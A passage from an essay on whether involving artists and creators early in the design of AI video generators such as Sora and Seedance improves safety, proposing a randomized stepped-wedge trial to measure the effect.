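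OpenAI's notice to studios about the opt-out rule would be on the third rung, and most artists' early access programmes would be on the fourth. Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020) apply a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look legitimate, and note that participation is often unpaid or unrecognised work.

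The critics support their argument with examples, which don't measure how often participants without power get their way. Such participants sometimes succeed. The artists who tried the first Sora had no vote on its release, but OpenAI still let paying users remove the watermark, a change that both the artists and the company's customers wanted. The critics' argument is more convincing for changes that would cost the company money, such as leaving an artist's work out of the training data.

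The studios had no formal role in designing Seedance either, but they could threaten to sue, and ByteDance stood to lose a market. Formal participation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for actual power.

### Which creators, and what they want

Developers choose who takes part in their programmes and have reason to choose people who like the product. A famous director can describe the problems directors face but may not know that a little-known photographer's pictures keep appearing in the output.

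Before the release of Seedance 2.5, a Chinese financial news outlet asked AI creators what they wanted from it and received 190 valid answers. According to 贝壳财经视频's *190位AI创作者最想让Seedance 2.5解决什么？* (2026), they cared most about long-standing problems in their work, and wanted long shots without visible mistakes, 30 seconds of stable video and a model that understood several references at once. The survey was about features, so it doesn't show whether these creators cared about copying. But a developer that relied on such a survey would learn how to make the tool more useful and little about the people it might harm.

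In this case, users' and studios' interests conflicted over one feature, the use of reference material. Users wanted it improved, but this feature of Seedance 2.0 had alarmed the studios. It lets film-makers keep their own characters looking the same from scene to scene, but it also lets other people put Iron Man in an advertisement.

Professional users may also ask for looser limits, as artists testing the first Sora did. If ByteDance consulted only directors, it would hear good reasons to remove its block on real faces. Actors might ask the company to keep the block until it can verify consent. Early involvement could therefore make the tool more or less safe, depending on whom the company invited.

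When users and the people whose faces are at stake disagree, a developer shouldn't settle the matter by vote, because the users could outnumber the others. It could consult the two groups separately, publish what each asked for, and give people the final say over their own likeness. Unions and artists' associations could choose some of the participants, so that the developer doesn't choose all its own critics. These organizations aren't perfectly representative, since many illustrators belong to no association.

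The Seedance agreement has the same limitation. The MPA can speak for the major studios, but the announcement quotes no performer, illustrator or independent film-maker. According to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0*, CapCut promised to work with "experts and creative communities" as Seedance 2.0 rolled out, which would involve more people, but only after release.

### How to test the claim

A developer could learn much more by bringing creators into different parts of a product at different times. Medical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial. They use it when everyone will eventually receive a treatment, and they randomize the order in which people get it.

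Suppose a company is building eight features for a video generator, including face uploads, speech and video extension. Each month, creators start work on two more features, chosen at random, until they have joined all eight. Every month, independent testers send the same set of requests to every feature. The engineers never see these requests, so they can't tune the filters to them.

When creators join the work on different features at different times, the features still waiting for them show how much safety would have improved anyway. Suppose face uploads and speech both fail 10% of tests in the first month. Creators then join the work on face uploads, where the failure rate falls to 6%, while the rate for speech falls to 8% without them. The better estimate of the creators' effect is a drop of two percentage points, rather than the four given by a before-and-after comparison, because the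 other two probably came from general improvements. The result becomes more convincing if speech shows a similar extra drop when creators join that work.

Features still waiting for creators to test them should get the same number of paid hours from ordinary red teamers. Otherwise any benefit might come from having more testers. The company would also have to record each suggestion, who made it and what happened to it, so that readers could see whether creators changed the design.

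The tests should cover copied characters, imitations of living artists and misuse of faces and voices, and include harmless requests to measure over-refusal. They should also cover harms that creators have no special reason to notice, such as fake news footage, in case attention to one problem leads engineers to neglect another. Creators who took no part in the design should judge the results, because participants might be too lenient toward a safeguard they had asked for. The judges should not know which version they are looking at.

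To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 3%, the testers would need about 1,500 independent requests for each version. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700. But thousands of requests can't make up for having only eight features, since one very good engineer could account for the improvement in any of them. Several companies would have to run the same trial before anyone could generalise from it.

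Features may also share a filter. If creators find a fault in face uploads and the fix also improves speech, the comparison will understate how much the creators helped. Comparing separate products would reduce this problem, but the products would differ in more ways from the start.

A university could test the effect of timing on a smaller scale by having eight teams of engineers each build safeguards around the same open image model over ten weeks. Illustrators would join four randomly chosen teams in the first week and the other four in the eighth, for the same total hours and pay. There are 70 ways to divide the teams like this, so if timing made no difference, the four early teams would have a one-in-70 chance (about 1.4%) of taking the top four places for safety. An experiment this small would miss a modest benefit, but it would be cheap and would separate the effect of timing from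 the effects of lawsuits and licensing deals.

Neither design would justify delaying the fix for a serious fault. If an illustrator found that a tool could undress people in photographs, the engineers should fix it everywhere immediately, even if that spoiled the comparison. The organisers should also publish their plan before starting and promise to report the results whatever they are. A company that expects to advertise its work with artists may not want to learn that the artists made no difference, so outsiders should hold the data.
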